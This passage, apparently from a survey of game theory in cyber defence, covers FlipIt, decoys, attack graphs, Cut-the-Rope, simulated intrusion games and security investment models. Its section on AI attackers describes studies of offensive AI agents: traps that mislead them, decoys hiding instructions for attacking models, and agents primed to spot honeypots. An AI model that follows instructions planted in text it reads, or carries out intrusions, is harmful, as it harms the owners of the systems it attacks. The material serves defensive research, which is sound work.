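All these intervals depend on what the keys are worth to the thief. If the thief is a foreign intelligence agency that values each key at $40 a year instead of $4, it recovers the cost of a break-in in nine days. The company would have to replace its keys that often, at a cost of $40 per key per year.

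Servers are easier to restore if they run as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. An administrator can replace one with a clean copy in a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine must be wiped and reinstalled. In the earlier example, cutting the defender's cost from 1 to 0.25 raises its share of control from 75% to almost 94%. However, the clean copy still contains the original flaw unless someone has patched it. FlipIt assigns the same cost to every break-in, but an intruder who has a working exploit can return with much less effort.

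Defenders can also make break-ins harder, for example by splitting a key among several servers so that an intruder has to capture all of them. Laszka and colleagues extended FlipIt to systems with several resources. Collins and colleagues describe two main lines of game-theoretic work on persistent intruders. One began with FlipIt, and the other models the intruder's progress through the stages of an attack.

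### How people play FlipIt

Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, recruited 310 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play FlipIt against a computer. Each person played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds. The computer moved at a regular interval of between one and five seconds, regardless of what the player did, and the interval changed from round to round. A move cost as much as one second of control earned. Some participants knew nothing about their opponent, while others knew that it moved regularly, how often it moved, or even when it would first move.

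A participant who moved right after each of the computer's moves would have earned almost 30 cents a round. Participants earned 11 cents on average, and a tie paid 10 cents. They improved with practice, though older participants improved less, and those who knew more about the computer generally did better. Nochenson and Grossklags expect that people would find the best response in longer games, but they did not test this.

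The payment rule also differed from FlipIt's payoffs. Participants earned money according to how far they beat the computer, so a move was worth making if it won them more than half a second of control, rather than the full second in FlipIt. The experiment measures how quickly people pick up an opponent's rhythm, but it can't show whether two people would settle at the equilibrium rates, because the computer never changed its behaviour in response. Basak, Cerny and colleagues (2018), in *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, used another version of the game to study whether individual differences could help a defender predict different types of attacker.

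### Decoys as signals

In FlipIt the attacker hides its moves from the defender. A defender can also hide things from the attacker, for example by adding fakes to a network. A honeypot is a computer or service that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who contacts it is probably an intruder. A canary, or honeytoken, is a fake password, key or file that serves the same purpose.

Game theorists can treat this kind of deception as a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and chooses a signal the other can see. The second player uses the signal to revise its beliefs and then acts. Here, the defender knows which machines are real and chooses what each one appears to be, and the attacker decides whether to attack.

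Suppose an attacker gains 9 from breaking into a real machine and loses 21 by attacking a decoy, because the attempt exposes it and wastes its exploit. If all the machines look the same and a share *s* of them are decoys, an attack is worth

9(1 − *s*) − 21*s* = 9 − 30*s*

on average. This falls to zero when *s* is 30%, and a rational attacker stops there. A company with 50 real machines needs 22 decoys to reach that share.

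The company needs many more decoys if they are imperfect. Suppose a scan flags 80% of the decoys and 10% of the real machines as suspicious. The machines that still look normal are 45 real ones and only about four decoys, so the attacker attacks those and ignores the rest. The company needs 97 decoys to make attacking the normal-looking machines too risky.

The defender can also make real machines look suspicious. Suppose a network has 80 real machines and 20 decoys. If they all look alike, an attack has an expected payoff of 9 − 30 × 0.2 = 3, so the attacker goes ahead. But if the defender makes all 20 decoys and 46 of the real machines look suspicious, 30.3% of the suspicious machines are decoys. Attacking one then has an expected payoff of 9 − 30 × 0.303 = −0.09, so the attacker avoids them. The 20 decoys protect 46 real machines, while the other 34 remain exposed.

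This works only if the defender can commit to it. Once the attacker avoids suspicious machines, the defender is tempted to make the other 34 look suspicious too. An attacker who expects this learns nothing from a machine's appearance, so each attack is again worth 3 and no machine is safe.

The 30% threshold also depends on the attacker's loss from hitting a decoy. If a decoy wastes only a little of the attacker's time, so that the loss is 1 instead of 21, the attacker keeps attacking until 90% of the machines are decoys. The company would then need 450 decoys to protect its 50 real machines. Decoys can therefore deter attackers much better when the defender responds quickly to anyone who touches one.

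### Professional testers against decoys

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 130 red teamers, professionals who attack an organisation's network to find its weaknesses. Each worked alone for two days on a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines, half running Windows and half running Linux. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which responded to scans much as real machines did but resisted every exploit. The researchers told some of the red teamers that there might be deception on the network.

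Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a full day's work by 123 of the testers. Their measures included the number of successful exploits the testers reported and the number of alerts from attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines.

| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts (average) |
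|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Testers who faced decoys also sent less traffic to the real machines, 0.24 gigabytes on average compared with 0.32. Six of them copied valuable files, compared with 13 of those who faced no decoys, a difference just short of statistical significance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran many comparisons and left out most of those that were not significant, so any single result near the threshold is weak evidence. The results for decoys are more convincing because several measures point the same way.

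Half of the machines in the networks with decoys were fake, well above the 30% in the example, yet the testers kept attacking. This doesn't contradict the model, because the testers were doing a paid job and lost only time when they attacked a decoy. The experiment therefore shows how much decoys distract attackers, but not whether they deter them. It also suggests that the testers couldn't tell decoys from real machines, since 52% of the commands in which they typed a machine's address contained a decoy's address, about the share expected from random choice.

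Warned testers set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those without a warning. They also aimed twice as many Metasploit attacks at decoys (Metasploit is a common attack tool). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning made people hunt for the deception. One warned tester wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

### AI attackers and decoys

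Attackers can now hand much of the work to AI agents, which are language models that run commands and tools on their own. An extra attempt takes an agent little effort, so it loses little by attacking a decoy unless the defender responds. The threshold calculation therefore predicts that an AI agent will attack machines it suspects are fake.

The security company Horizon3.ai reports this behaviour in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 AI models 174 samples of the kind of information an intruder collects, such as file listings and web responses, and asked the models what they would attack. The models chose traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red teamers in an earlier study. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still chose it 73% of the time.

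Horizon3.ai treats this as a gap between what the models recognise and what they do. It could also be a reasonable choice, since a model risks nothing by marking a line of text as worth attacking. The models also found real weaknesses 78% of the time, compared with 44% for the human testers. Decoys made the humans choose fewer real weaknesses but had no clear effect on the models. Horizon3.ai therefore recommends using decoys to detect AI attackers and advises against relying on them to draw attackers away from real targets. Its chief executive, Snehal Antani, says in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) that capable attackers may still recognise deception, so companies also need to patch their software and limit access.

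Tracebit, which sells decoys, reached a different conclusion about diverting attackers in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). The paper describes 773 runs in which agents based on seven models attacked a test system on Amazon's cloud for up to two hours each. With ordinary canaries, agents achieved at least one of their goals in 70 of 71 runs. When Tracebit added nine further traps, such as encryption that drew agents into trying to crack it, agents succeeded in 13 of 70.

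The most effective trap against several models was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. With four of the models, it reduced successful runs from 39 out of 40 to 2 out of 40. This trick of making real machines look suspicious worked because the agents believed the report. Attackers who learn that defenders plant such reports have less reason to believe them, and Tracebit expects its research to end up in the training data of future models.

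More capable models were harder to fool. Against all nine traps together, OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, although its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9. Anthropic's Opus succeeded in 3 of 10 and the Chinese model GLM in 2 of 10, while the other four models never succeeded. Horizon3.ai's and Tracebit's results are compatible, because Horizon3.ai tested whether ordinary bait draws attention away from real targets, while Tracebit used traps that wasted time or gave false information about the targets. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and Tracebit acknowledges its bias.

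University researchers Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky have also designed traps for AI attackers. Their paper *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes how to use the models' limited memory and other weaknesses to mislead them or trap them in endless loops. Some designs hide instructions for the attacking model in the decoy's text, but *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

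Ghifiardi (2026), an independent researcher, tested in *Optional Traps* whether decoys add anything once the defender has fixed the real flaw. The target was a small test service that leaked a secret key on one of its pages. In two exploratory runs, an agent found the key, used it to copy the protected records and never touched the decoys placed elsewhere on the service.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 under each of three conditions. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place, and in none when Ghifiardi removed the leak or replaced the real key with a fake one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the leak did, but it exposed the agent in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system then blocked the agent automatically. Both models were far weaker than the leading ones, so the results may not carry over to the most capable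 attackers.

Attackers can also prepare their agents for decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) compares agents that differed only in whether they had instructions about recognising deception. Those with the instructions identified 97% of a set of widely used honeypots, compared with 19% for those without. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, treat the attacker's choice as a budget problem much like the threshold calculation. Each attack uses part of a fixed budget for running the model, so an agent that suspects a honeypot has to decide whether to continue or move on. In their tests, agents that used a honeypot detector to make this choice used their budget effectively and broke into real machines in a group that also contained honeypots.

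Honeypots and canaries also depend on legitimate users leaving them alone, which is less certain when those users are AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with legitimate access already had the correct key in its instructions. It fetched and used the fake key instead, and the system blocked it as an intruder. Ghifiardi recommends responses that defenders can easily reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

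## Games on attack graphs

FlipIt and the decoy games treat a break-in as a single move, but intruders usually need several. Someone who wants a customer database might get into an employee's laptop, find an administrator's password on it, and use it to log in to the database. An attack graph maps the steps an intruder can take through a system towards a target. Defenders use it to decide where to stop the intruder.

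### From a network to a game

To build an attack graph, a security team records which machines can connect to which others and what software each one runs. It looks up the known vulnerabilities in that software and notes what access an intruder needs to exploit each one and what access the exploit gives. A program then links two vulnerabilities wherever exploiting the first gives the access that the second requires. Each node stands for access the intruder has gained, such as an ordinary user's account on a laptop or full control of a server. Each arrow stands for an exploit that leads from one node to the next, and a chain of arrows that ends at the target is an attack path.

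The graph leaves out zero-days and anything else the team doesn't know about, and it grows quickly. The example in *Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) has only a desktop computer and two servers, but its graph has ten nodes and eight paths. An intruder choosing between two exploits at each of 30 stages would have more than a billion possible paths. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) therefore advises keeping the graph's complexity in mind from the start.

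*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) models an attack graph as a game in which each path is an attacker strategy. The game ends when the attacker reaches the target. The defender can't protect every node at once and usually doesn't know how far the attacker has got, so it acts at randomly chosen places.

### Two paths and a shared step

Suppose two paths lead to a company's database. Path A starts at a web server, and attacks on it succeed 80% of the time if nobody interferes. Path B starts at an employee's laptop, and attacks on it succeed 40% of the time. Both end with a login through the same gateway. Each day the company can guard one path, which blocks it completely, or check the gateway, which stops three-quarters of the attempts on either path. The attacker's chances of success are as follows.

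| | Attacker takes path A | Attacker takes path B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks the gateway** | 20% | 10% |
| **Company guards path A** | 0% | 40% |
| **Company guards path B** | 80% | 0% |

If the company always checks the gateway, the attacker takes path A and succeeds 20% of the time. The company can do better by guarding path A on some days. If it checks the gateway on a share *s* of days and guards path A on the rest, path A succeeds with probability 0.2*s* and path B with probability 0.1*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*). When *s* is 80%, both paths succeed 16% of the time. Guarding path B never helps, because it leaves path A open, which is too dangerous.

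Without the gateway, the company's best strategy would be to guard path A two days in three and path B on the remaining days, and the attacker would succeed 26.7% of the time. The gateway helps only if the check there is good enough. If it stopped half of the attempts instead of three-quarters, the company still could not reduce the attacker's success rate below 26.7%.

### Cut-the-Rope

In the database example, the company knows that the attacker starts at the beginning of a path, but in Cut-the-Rope the intruder is already somewhere inside the network and the defender doesn't know where. The intruder leaves a backdoor on each machine it captures so it can return, and this chain of backdoors is the rope. In each round, the defender checks one node, for example by reinstalling a machine or changing its passwords. If the intruder's path runs through that node, the check cuts the rope and sends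 the intruder back to the node before it. The intruder can then try again, and the defender never finds out whether the check cut the rope.

The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching the target before the next check. Unlike in FlipIt, how long the attacker stays doesn't matter, because a few minutes controlling a power plant's cooling system could be enough to cause a disaster.

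The formula needs an estimate of the intruder's speed. Rass, König and colleagues (2023), in *Game-theoretic APT defense*, write λ for the average number of steps the intruder takes between checks. For example, λ is 14 if the intruder takes two steps a day and the defender checks once a week. The actual number of steps varies at random around this average, following a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen at a steady rate. If the intruder starts *L* steps from the target, the probability that it is *n* steps further along at the next check is

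(λⁿ/*n*!) ÷ (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᴸ/*L*!).

Setting *n* equal to *L* gives the probability that the attacker has reached the target. Since the defender doesn't know where the attacker starts, it treats every node except the target as an equally likely starting point and averages the results.

Suppose a desktop computer leads to a database by two routes. The short route goes through a file server, and the long one goes through a web server and then a backup server. If λ is 2, the weights for an intruder on the desktop taking zero, one and two steps along the short route are 1, 2 and 2, so the intruder reaches the database with probability 2/5. An intruder already on the file server reaches it with probability 2/3. The average over all four machines, counting zero for the two that are not on the short route, is 26.7%. The average for the long route is higher, at 31.9%, because it has one more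 machine on which the intruder may already be.

The defender closes a route for the round by checking the last machine before the database. The minimax strategy is to check the file server 46% of the time and the backup server 54%, which limits the intruder's chance of success to 14.5%. If the intruder is half as fast, the split barely changes, to 48% and 52%, but the chance of success falls to 9.1%. Rass and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. A defender who misjudges the intruder's speed will misjudge the risk too, but will probably still check the right places.

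The formula also gives a lower probability of success than its assumptions imply, because it leaves out cases in which the intruder has time for more steps than remain on the path. If λ is 2, an intruder two steps from the database has time for at least two steps 59% of the time, but the formula gives 40%.

The 2023 paper corrects errors in the 2019 paper's program, which included steps that weren't in the graph. It also adds versions in which checks come at random times or some exploits are harder than others. On the attack graphs of two industrial robots, the computed defence did much better than guarding the shortest or easiest path, by the model's own measure of success.

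Rass and colleagues warn against using the attacker's equilibrium strategy to guess where an intruder is, because the game can have many equilibria with different attack paths. The defender's strategy guarantees the same limit whichever path the attacker chooses.

### Intruders who change their route

The intruder in Cut-the-Rope commits to a whole path in advance. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) let the intruder choose again at every node, using what it knows about the defence. The intruder's task becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker taking a series of steps with partly random results.

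The defender places a few detectors on the graph and returns at random times. In the experiments, the intruder takes an average of two steps per defender visit, so the chance of completing at least *n* steps between visits is (2/3)ⁿ, or 44% for two steps and 13% for five.

Kouam and Rass compare intruders who know exactly where the detectors are, intruders who know only their probable locations, and intruders who know nothing and treat every placement as equally likely. In one of their examples, two short routes each succeed 80% of the time and a long one succeeds 35% of the time, and the defender places a single detector on one of the short routes. An intruder who can see the detector takes the other short route and still succeeds 80% of the time. An intruder who can't see it and picks a short route at random succeeds only 40% of the time. Kouam and Rass therefore suggest that defenders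 leak misleading information about their detectors.

Much of the defender's disadvantage here comes from keeping the detector in a fixed place. Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements because companies often find random ones hard to carry out. But a defender who randomly moves the detector between the two short routes also limits the intruder to 40%, even if the intruder knows the probabilities.

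The intruder's knowledge matters more in some graphs than in others. In the graph of the MiR100, a mobile robot that carries goods around warehouses and factories, most routes pass through a few nodes, and the best placement is the same against all three intruders. When the defender places five detectors this way, the intruder succeeds 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% if the defender guards the shortest paths. The graph of Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application, has four largely separate lines of attack, and the best placement depends on what the intruder knows. Five detectors reduce the intruder's success rate to 9%, compared with 27.5% for guarding the shortest paths. One of the most useful places to protect is a database that two of the lines share.

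These figures assume that detectors never miss an intruder and that the defender doesn't learn from alerts.

### Games too large to solve

In practice, defenders learn from alerts, and intruders learn from scanning the network. A partially observable stochastic game, in which each player sees only part of the situation, is a much more realistic model of an intrusion, but it is far too large to solve exactly.

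A network of 50 machines, each either clean or compromised, has 2⁵⁰ possible states, more than a quadrillion. A perfectly rational defender would assign a probability to each state and revise them all after every alert. It would also have to consider what the attacker believes, since this affects what the attacker does next. A full strategy must specify an action for every possible history of observations. If a defender could observe one of ten things each hour, there would be 10²⁴ possible histories after a single day.

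*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) approximates such a game by simulation. The simulated network contains machines that do useful work, and its vulnerabilities come from NIST's public database. The attacker can scan for machines or exploit them. The defender can run scans, clean or update machines, restore saved copies and cut connections, and most of these actions incur a penalty or interrupt work. Each player acts on a limited record of recent observations instead of tracking every probability.

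The method for finding an equilibrium starts with a few strategies for each player and solves the small game they form. It then looks for a better response to each player's equilibrium strategy, adds any it finds to the game, and repeats until it finds no better response for either player.

In the two-path example, suppose the company starts with only the gateway check and the attacker with only path A. The company's best response to path A is to guard it, so the method adds that option. The attacker's best response is then to take path B, which the method also adds. With two strategies on each side, the solution is the 80–20 split found earlier. Guarding path B would not improve on that split, so the method stops without adding that option.

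In CyGym, the strategies are too complex for the program to find a best response, so it uses reinforcement learning to look for a good one, improving a strategy by trial and error in the simulator. The program estimates the value of each action on each machine and combines the most promising actions. This can miss attacks that work only when they hit two machines together.

Lanier and Vorobeychik tested the method on a network designed to resemble the targets of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has been breaking into critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021. The simulation starts with 40% of the machines compromised. The table shows the average payoffs when the attacker uses the strategy the method found.

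| Defender's strategy | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy found by the method | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| No defence | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset everything every 30 | −442.2 | 840 |

The routine of scans and resets limited the attacker most but was by far the worst for the defender, probably because resets interrupt work and discard some of what the machines have finished. The computed defence was the best for the defender, even though the attacker did slightly better against it than against no defence. Both players can do better at once because the game isn't zero-sum, and the defender's payoff includes the work its machines complete.

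The simulator can also give the attacker a zero-day. The defender knows the range of exploits the attacker might have, but not which one until the attacker uses it. The computed defence again did best, with a payoff of −32.4 compared with −108.4 for no defence. In both versions, the comparison covers only a few simple alternatives, so the training may have missed a better strategy.

The defender scanned less when work was more valuable, because scans interrupt work. It also scanned less on larger networks, where each scan covers a smaller share of the machines, even though the attacker compromised more machines there.

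### Generative Cut-the-Rope

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, use a language model to build the attack graph from the log of an AI agent that is testing a system for weaknesses. A program then solves a version of the game Cut-the-Rope on the graph. The agent receives the result as written advice about which paths look promising and where the obstacles are, and the cycle repeats as the test continues.

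On logs from five real security tests, the language models found 70–90% of the key nodes that human experts had marked, in about a minute or less compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the experts. A log doesn't show how likely each step is to succeed, so the researchers replaced the probabilities in the graph with scores for the effort the agent had spent. The game's solution can therefore help rank the paths, but the success rates it gives are not forecasts.

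To test the advice, the researchers ran an agent 44 times against a practice system with one well-known vulnerability from 2014.

| Advice to the agent | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Written by fixed rules | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Written by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

The paper's summary reports that adding the advice raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. But the 20.0% rate was for agents that already had advice based on the equilibrium, worded by fixed rules. Agents without any advice succeeded 13.3% of the time.

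The samples are small. Even if the advice made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 13.3% and 42.9% would appear by chance about one time in nine. A gap as large as the one between 20.0% and 42.9% would appear about one time in four.

The experiment also can't show how much game theory contributed, because no group received a language model's advice without the equilibrium. When fixed rules turned the equilibrium into advice, the agents had only one more success than they did without advice. The gain was larger when a language model wrote the advice. Seven of the nine researchers work at Alias Robotics, which sells the language model that the agents used.

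Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also staged contests in which each side attacked the other's system while defending its own. Against teams without advice, teams with advice only for their attacking agent lost 43% of the time and won 33% in one contest, and lost 24% and won 19% in the other, with the rest tied. Teams with advice only for their defending agent won more often than they lost, by 57% to 29% and 25% to 15% respectively. The researchers suspect that the advised attackers kept trying a path after it had closed.

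## How much to spend on defence

In most of the games so far, the defender has fixed resources and chooses where to use them. A company also has to decide how much to spend.

### The 37% rule

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known answer for a single company. Suppose the theft of a customer database would cost a company $500,000, the chance of an attempted theft this year is 80%, and half of all attempts would succeed. The expected loss is then $200,000. Extra security spending lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but each dollar helps less than the one before. Suppose spending *z* dollars divides this chance by 1 + *z*/100,000.

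Spending $100,000 would halve the expected loss to $100,000, but the total cost would be $200,000, the same as spending nothing. The company should stop when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens at $41,421, where the expected loss is $141,421 and the total cost is $182,843.

The company therefore spends 21% of its original expected loss. With this formula, the best amount is never more than 25% of that loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, it is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Here the 37% ceiling is about $74,000, even though a theft would cost $500,000.

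In the second family, very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect, so the best amount to spend first rises and then falls as an attack's initial chance of success increases. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only if that chance is between about 10% and 70%. They also describe a company that plans to sell one of its divisions, where guarding against the remaining leaks achieves little if many people already know about the plan.

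The rule assumes that the company cares only about average losses, which is unrealistic if a breach could bankrupt it. It also assumes that the first dollar spent buys some protection, so it can fail if the company needs a $150,000 monitoring system that does nothing until the company has paid for it in full. Finally, it assumes that there is only one threat.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every formula that meets their basic conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. In Willemson's formula, enough money removes the threat completely. Suppose the expected loss after spending *z* is

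200,000 × (1 − *z*/200,000)ᵏ.

If *k* is just above 2, the best amount to spend is almost $100,000, or half the original expected loss. Values of *k* between 1 and 2 violate only a technical smoothness condition, and they raise the share of the expected loss worth spending. That share can reach 79% when *k* is 1.1, and it approaches 100% as *k* approaches 1. Each dollar then buys nearly as much protection as the one before, so the company has reason to keep spending until the threat is almost gone.

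According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to many more formulas, while Hausken found other exceptions. Willemson points out that nobody has a reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families of formulas describes a real system. The 37% figure is therefore a rule of thumb for threats that become steadily harder to reduce.

### An attacker who reacts

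Gordon and Loeb assume that the chance of an attempted attack stays the same however much the company spends, and they acknowledge that their model ignores how attackers respond. A contest model includes this response. In the simplest version, if the attacker puts in effort *a* and the company puts in effort *d*, the chance of a breach is the attacker's share of the total effort, *a*/(*a* + *d*).

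Suppose a breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the company 30, and a unit of effort costs either side 1. The payoffs are

attacker: 10*a*/(*a* + *d*) − *a*

company: −30*a*/(*a* + *d*) − *d*

Each side adds effort until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, so 10*d*/(*a* + *d*)² = 1 for the attacker and 30*a*/(*a* + *d*)² = 1 for the company. The company therefore puts in three times as much effort as the attacker (5.625 against 1.875), and the chance of a breach is 25%. The company loses 7.5 to breaches on average, which brings its total cost, including effort, to about 13.1.

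If the attacker's costs halve, the company's effort is only 1.5 times the attacker's and the chance of a breach rises to 40%. The company puts in 7.2, more than before, but its total cost still rises to 19.2. If the company's costs also halve, the chance of a breach returns to 25%.

These results assume that both sides choose at the same time. A company that can commit first, as in the Stackelberg games, does better. With the original costs, it can spend 10 and make even the smallest attack unprofitable, for a total cost of 10 instead of 13.1. If the attacker's costs halve, deterrence requires spending 20, and the company's best choice is to spend 11.25 and accept a 25% chance of a breach, for a total cost of 18.75.

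Commitment can also make it worthwhile to spend more than the ceilings allow. If the attacker's effort never changed, the contest formula would belong to Gordon and Loeb's first family, with a ceiling of 25% of the loss an undefended company expects. That loss is 30, so the 10 spent on deterrence is 33% of it. If a breach were worth 14 to the attacker, the company's best choice would be to spend 14, or 47%. The extra spending is worthwhile because it discourages the attacker as well as blocking attacks.

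The result also depends on the formula. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* makes the chance of failure depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their shares. If the company's ratio of cost to stake is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the company has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. Here, the company's ratio is 1/30 and the attacker's is 1/10, so the attacker gives up. Halving the attacker's costs lowers its ratio to 1/20, which is still above 1/30, so it still gives up and the breach rate doesn't change. In the model based on shares, the same fall in costs raises the breach rate from 25% to 40%.

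### Security that depends on other companies

A company's safety often depends on what others spend. Varian distinguishes three cases, in which security depends on everyone's total effort, on the lowest effort anyone makes (the weakest link) or on the highest (the best shot). He illustrates them with city walls, but each also applies to some software.

The total-effort model fits the search for flaws in a shared open-source library, where every hour of review helps all users. Suppose 25 companies use the library, and each has an expected loss of 4/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the total number of units of review and each unit costs 1. A company acting alone would pay for one unit, because a second would save it less than 1. Once one company has paid for that unit, no company has a reason to add more. Their combined expected loss is then 50, plus the 1 spent on review.

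Together, the companies would do best with nine units of review, which would cut their total cost from 51 to 19. They buy less because whoever pays for a unit bears all of its cost but gets only a twenty-fifth of the benefit. The gap widens as more companies use the library, since the best amount of review rises while the actual amount stays at one unit. If one company had a higher expected loss, 9/(1 + *x*), it would pay for two units and the rest would pay for none.

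Writing a patch fits the best-shot case, because one good patch protects everyone and a second adds nothing. Again, only the company with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and it does too little. That company may also not be the one that can do the work for the least money. A bank with a lot at stake might write a patch for a software library that the library's maintainer could have written for half the cost.

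The weakest-link case fits a group of connected suppliers, where an intruder enters through the least protected one and reaches the others. Suppose the 25 companies again lose 4/(1 + *x*) each, but *x* is now the lowest effort among them. If all the others put in one unit, each company wants to do the same, and this is also the best level for the group, so identical companies need not underinvest. But if the others do nothing, a company's own effort is wasted, so doing nothing is an equilibrium too. Varian shows that only the better equilibrium remains if the companies act in turn and each can see what the earlier ones did. In the total-effort case, acting in turn can make things worse, because the first company may do nothing and leave the work to one with less at stake.

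Real suppliers are not identical. Suppose one of the 25 would lose only 1/(1 + *x*). Its best choice is to invest nothing, so the other 24 have no reason to invest either. If all 25 invested one unit, each of the 24 would be better off by 1, while that supplier would be worse off by only 0.5. A small subsidy to that supplier would solve the problem, but each company would prefer someone else to pay it.

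Liability can also help. In the total-effort case, Varian proposes fining whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In the library example, that company would then choose all nine units. But if the victims receive the money, they have less reason to avoid harm and may even welcome it. In the weakest-link case, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it fell below a required standard of care.

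### How AI changes the balance

Two recent models describe what happens when both attackers and defenders use AI, and a third covers how much to spend on protecting an AI system. None of the three uses inputs estimated from records of real attacks.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI, for example by learning to evade its detectors. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time when neither side uses AI, and the defender's AI reduces this to 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of attacks, the rate rises to 11%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the rate reaches 17%. This weakening effect is larger when the defender has invested more, so defensive spending gives the attacker an extra reason to invest.

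Most companies have to defend several attack surfaces, such as e-mail, laptops and cloud accounts. If a security team can analyse only a fixed number of alerts, each new surface takes attention away from the others. Suppose that with one surface, the first unit of defensive AI changes the chance of a breach twice as much as the first unit of offensive AI. With ten surfaces, the attacker's unit has five times the effect of the defender's. But if the team can use what it learns on each surface to detect attacks on all the others, the defender's two-to-one advantage returns. If that information is only half as useful on other surfaces, the two units have about the same effect.

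This result depends on the capacity for analysing alerts being fixed. If capacity grows with the number of surfaces, the defender keeps its advantage. Bono also assumes that the surfaces are identical and leaves out the cost of linking them. Even with perfect links, each extra surface gives the attacker another way in, so the overall chance of a breach still rises.

Bono applies the same reasoning to groups of companies. Attackers choose the most profitable target, so a company that strengthens its own defences partly diverts attacks to other companies. Companies may therefore spend too much on private defence, the opposite of Varian's result, and share too little information about attacks. Bono argues this informally and doesn't derive it from a game with several defenders.

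Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulated 100 rounds of a ransomware game between one attacker and nine targets. Each player has an AI level, and an attack's chance of success depends on the ratio of the attacker's level to the target's. The chance is 63% if the levels are equal, 86% if the attacker's is twice the target's and 39% if it is half. An attack costs 20% of the value of the target's data. The attacker raises its ransom demand by 10% after a payment and lowers it by 10% after a refusal, and victims pay whenever the demand is no more than the data are worth to them.

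The attacker's funds grew over the game, and the attacker finished with a higher AI level than six of the nine targets. Li and Liao conclude that AI tends to favour attackers, probably because an attacker learns from all its targets while each target learns only from its own experience.

The assumptions explain much of this result. If the ransom is close to the value of the data, an attack is profitable whenever it succeeds more than 20% of the time, and a target would need an AI level about 4.5 times the attacker's to prevent that. The explanation about learning is weaker, because in the published equations the number of targets doesn't affect how fast the attacker improves, and past success only magnifies a random factor that is as likely to slow progress as to speed it up. The game also leaves out law enforcement, although Li and Liao note that ransomware income fell in 2024 after action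 against two large gangs, LockBit and BlackCat.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies systems built on language models, which attackers can manipulate through the text the systems read. The defender commits to spending on testing, which helps it find a flaw before the attacker does, and on incident response, which shortens the time that a successful attacker can use the flaw. The attacker sees these choices and then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

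The chance of a break-in is the attacker's share of the combined search speed, as in the contest. The attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ *v* × *r* ÷ *c*,

where *v* is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system, *r* is how fast a unit of effort finds flaws and *c* is the cost of that effort. Because only the product matters, the defender can deter the attacker with fast testing, fast repair or a mixture. When it pays for both, the cheapest mixture spreads the total cost of the two rates, including what the defender already had, equally between them.

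In one of their examples, both rates start at 1, *v* is 4, *r* is 1 and the defender loses 8 per unit of time that an attacker is inside. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 0.6, and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 1.2. The table shows the defender's best choice as attacks become cheaper. The defender's total cost is its spending plus its expected loss.

| Attacker's cost (*c*) | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of break-in | Total cost | Cost of full deterrence |
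|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
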